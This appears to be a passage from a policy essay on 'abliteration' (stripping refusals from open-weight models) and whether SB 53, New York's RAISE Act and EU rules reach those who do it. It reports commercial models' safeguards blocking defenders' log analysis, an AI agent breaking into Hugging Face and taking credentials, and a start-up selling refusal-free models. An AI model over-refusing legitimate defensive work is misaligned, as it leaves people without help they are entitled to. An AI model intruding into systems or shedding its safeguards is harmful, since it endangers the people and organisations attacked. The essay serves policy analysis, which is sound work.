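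Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It has also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers ask. This suggests that a developer who delays a release should use the time more for repairing flaws than for working on refusals. The delay made harmless users wait two weeks. But two weeks is very short when many organisations take months to install an update. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

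A company could also keep the weights permanently and sell access, which would prevent refusal removal for that model unless someone stole the weights. But a closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an AI agent that had broken into its systems and taken some internal data and credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* notes that US policymakers were debating at the time whether to restrict such open-weight models.

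The episode is good evidence that defenders lose something if no capable open-weight model exists. It is weaker evidence for refusal-removal tools, because the reports describe the defenders using GLM-5.2 and not an uncensored version of it. The commercial companies could also have avoided the problem by checking who was asking, because they run their own models.

### Laws that stop short of hobbyists

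California's SB 53 is the first American state law written for the most powerful models, and it places duties on the companies that train them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later modifications. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train it.

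When a hobbyist uncensors a frontier model, the edited copy may still be a frontier model because the original training counts, but the hobbyist is not a frontier developer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Passing a thousand requests of 100 tokens each through a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly seven billion times below the threshold. Even a tool that repeated this hundreds of times to find the best edit would stay far below the threshold.

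SB 53 applies to companies that publish model weights, because it treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. A frontier developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not explicitly require them to test a model with its refusals removed. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, a limit that resembles the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.

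Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The amended version dropped this and adopted California's definition almost word for word. Abliteration isn't distillation, so even the earlier wording would probably have missed hobbyists who use it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the new wording, which counts modifications that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds the scope of the two laws identical apart from a few qualifiers, such as New York's exemption for academic research at accredited colleges.

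The European Union's rules come closest to covering people who modify models, but their threshold also excludes hobbyists. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That rule is meant for companies that retrain a model extensively. Abliteration can completely change how a model responds to dangerous requests while using almost no computing, so the amount of computing is the wrong test for this kind of modification.

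California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for more legislation. The law also requires a state department to review its definitions every year. But extending the present duties to hobbyists would make little sense, because a person who uploads one edited file can't assess catastrophic risks, and many would upload it anonymously from another country.

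Commercial services are a more practical target. The Californian start-up modified GLM-5.3 rather than training it, so SB 53 does not treat it as a frontier developer if it used only the small amount of computing that abliteration needs. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it shocking that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without oversight while American technology helped build and run the models. At the time, the federal government did not require developers to include particular safeguards, and its voluntary framework for pre-release checks did not cover open-source models.

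McGuire has more reason for alarm than the company's small size might suggest, because a hosted service lets people use the largest models without the hardware to run them. But such a service is also easier to regulate than a downloadable file. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the start-up does not offer its modified weights for download. If a regulator closed the service or required it to identify its customers, no copies of that version would still be circulating.

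Identity checks would barely inconvenience professional security testers, whose clients already know who they are, but would be a greater burden on people who pay for such a service because they want privacy. The best objection is that a determined customer can rent large machines and run one of the uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 that other people have published. But doing so takes money and some skill, and it usually leaves records with the rental company, which could make its own checks.

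### Defences that work whatever model is used

Uren thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos on their desk. He wants them to put more effort into securing computer systems and less into strong guardrails and export bans. The hacker in Addis Ababa supports his case, because stronger rules for open-weight models would not have stopped someone who used closed ones, but better security at the 14 companies might have.

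Repairing a software flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whether their AI model is open or closed and however many people use it, without restricting what anyone can read or write. The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw in autumn 2026 exploited only known kinds of weakness, so familiar precautions would have helped against them. Repairs also spread the way removal tools do, because once one maintainer fixes a program, everyone can get the fix for free. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a project to improve open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and whole industries use.

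The difficulty is that every organisation must install the repair, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. A hospital may have to replace old scanners because they can't be updated. AI also shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack, as the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that month. Uren himself says the task will take a lot of work. Until organisations have done much more of it, measures that delay attackers or deter beginners still have some value, even if they can't solve the problem completely.

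His argument also applies poorly to biology. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems, and developing a vaccine takes months at best. Restricting knowledge and materials is therefore more useful against pathogens than against malware, and it inconveniences fewer people.

Screening DNA orders is the clearest example. A company that makes DNA compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from an uncensored model, a commercial chatbot or a textbook. Most researchers never order anything that raises concern, and the others lose some time proving who they are.

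Screening fails if a buyer can find a supplier that does not screen, and many countries have left it voluntary. It also does not stop someone who already works with a pathogen, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters did. A lone outsider has no colleague with access to laboratory samples and depends far more on ordering by post. Compulsory screening would therefore be most useful against the people police are least likely to find by watching groups.
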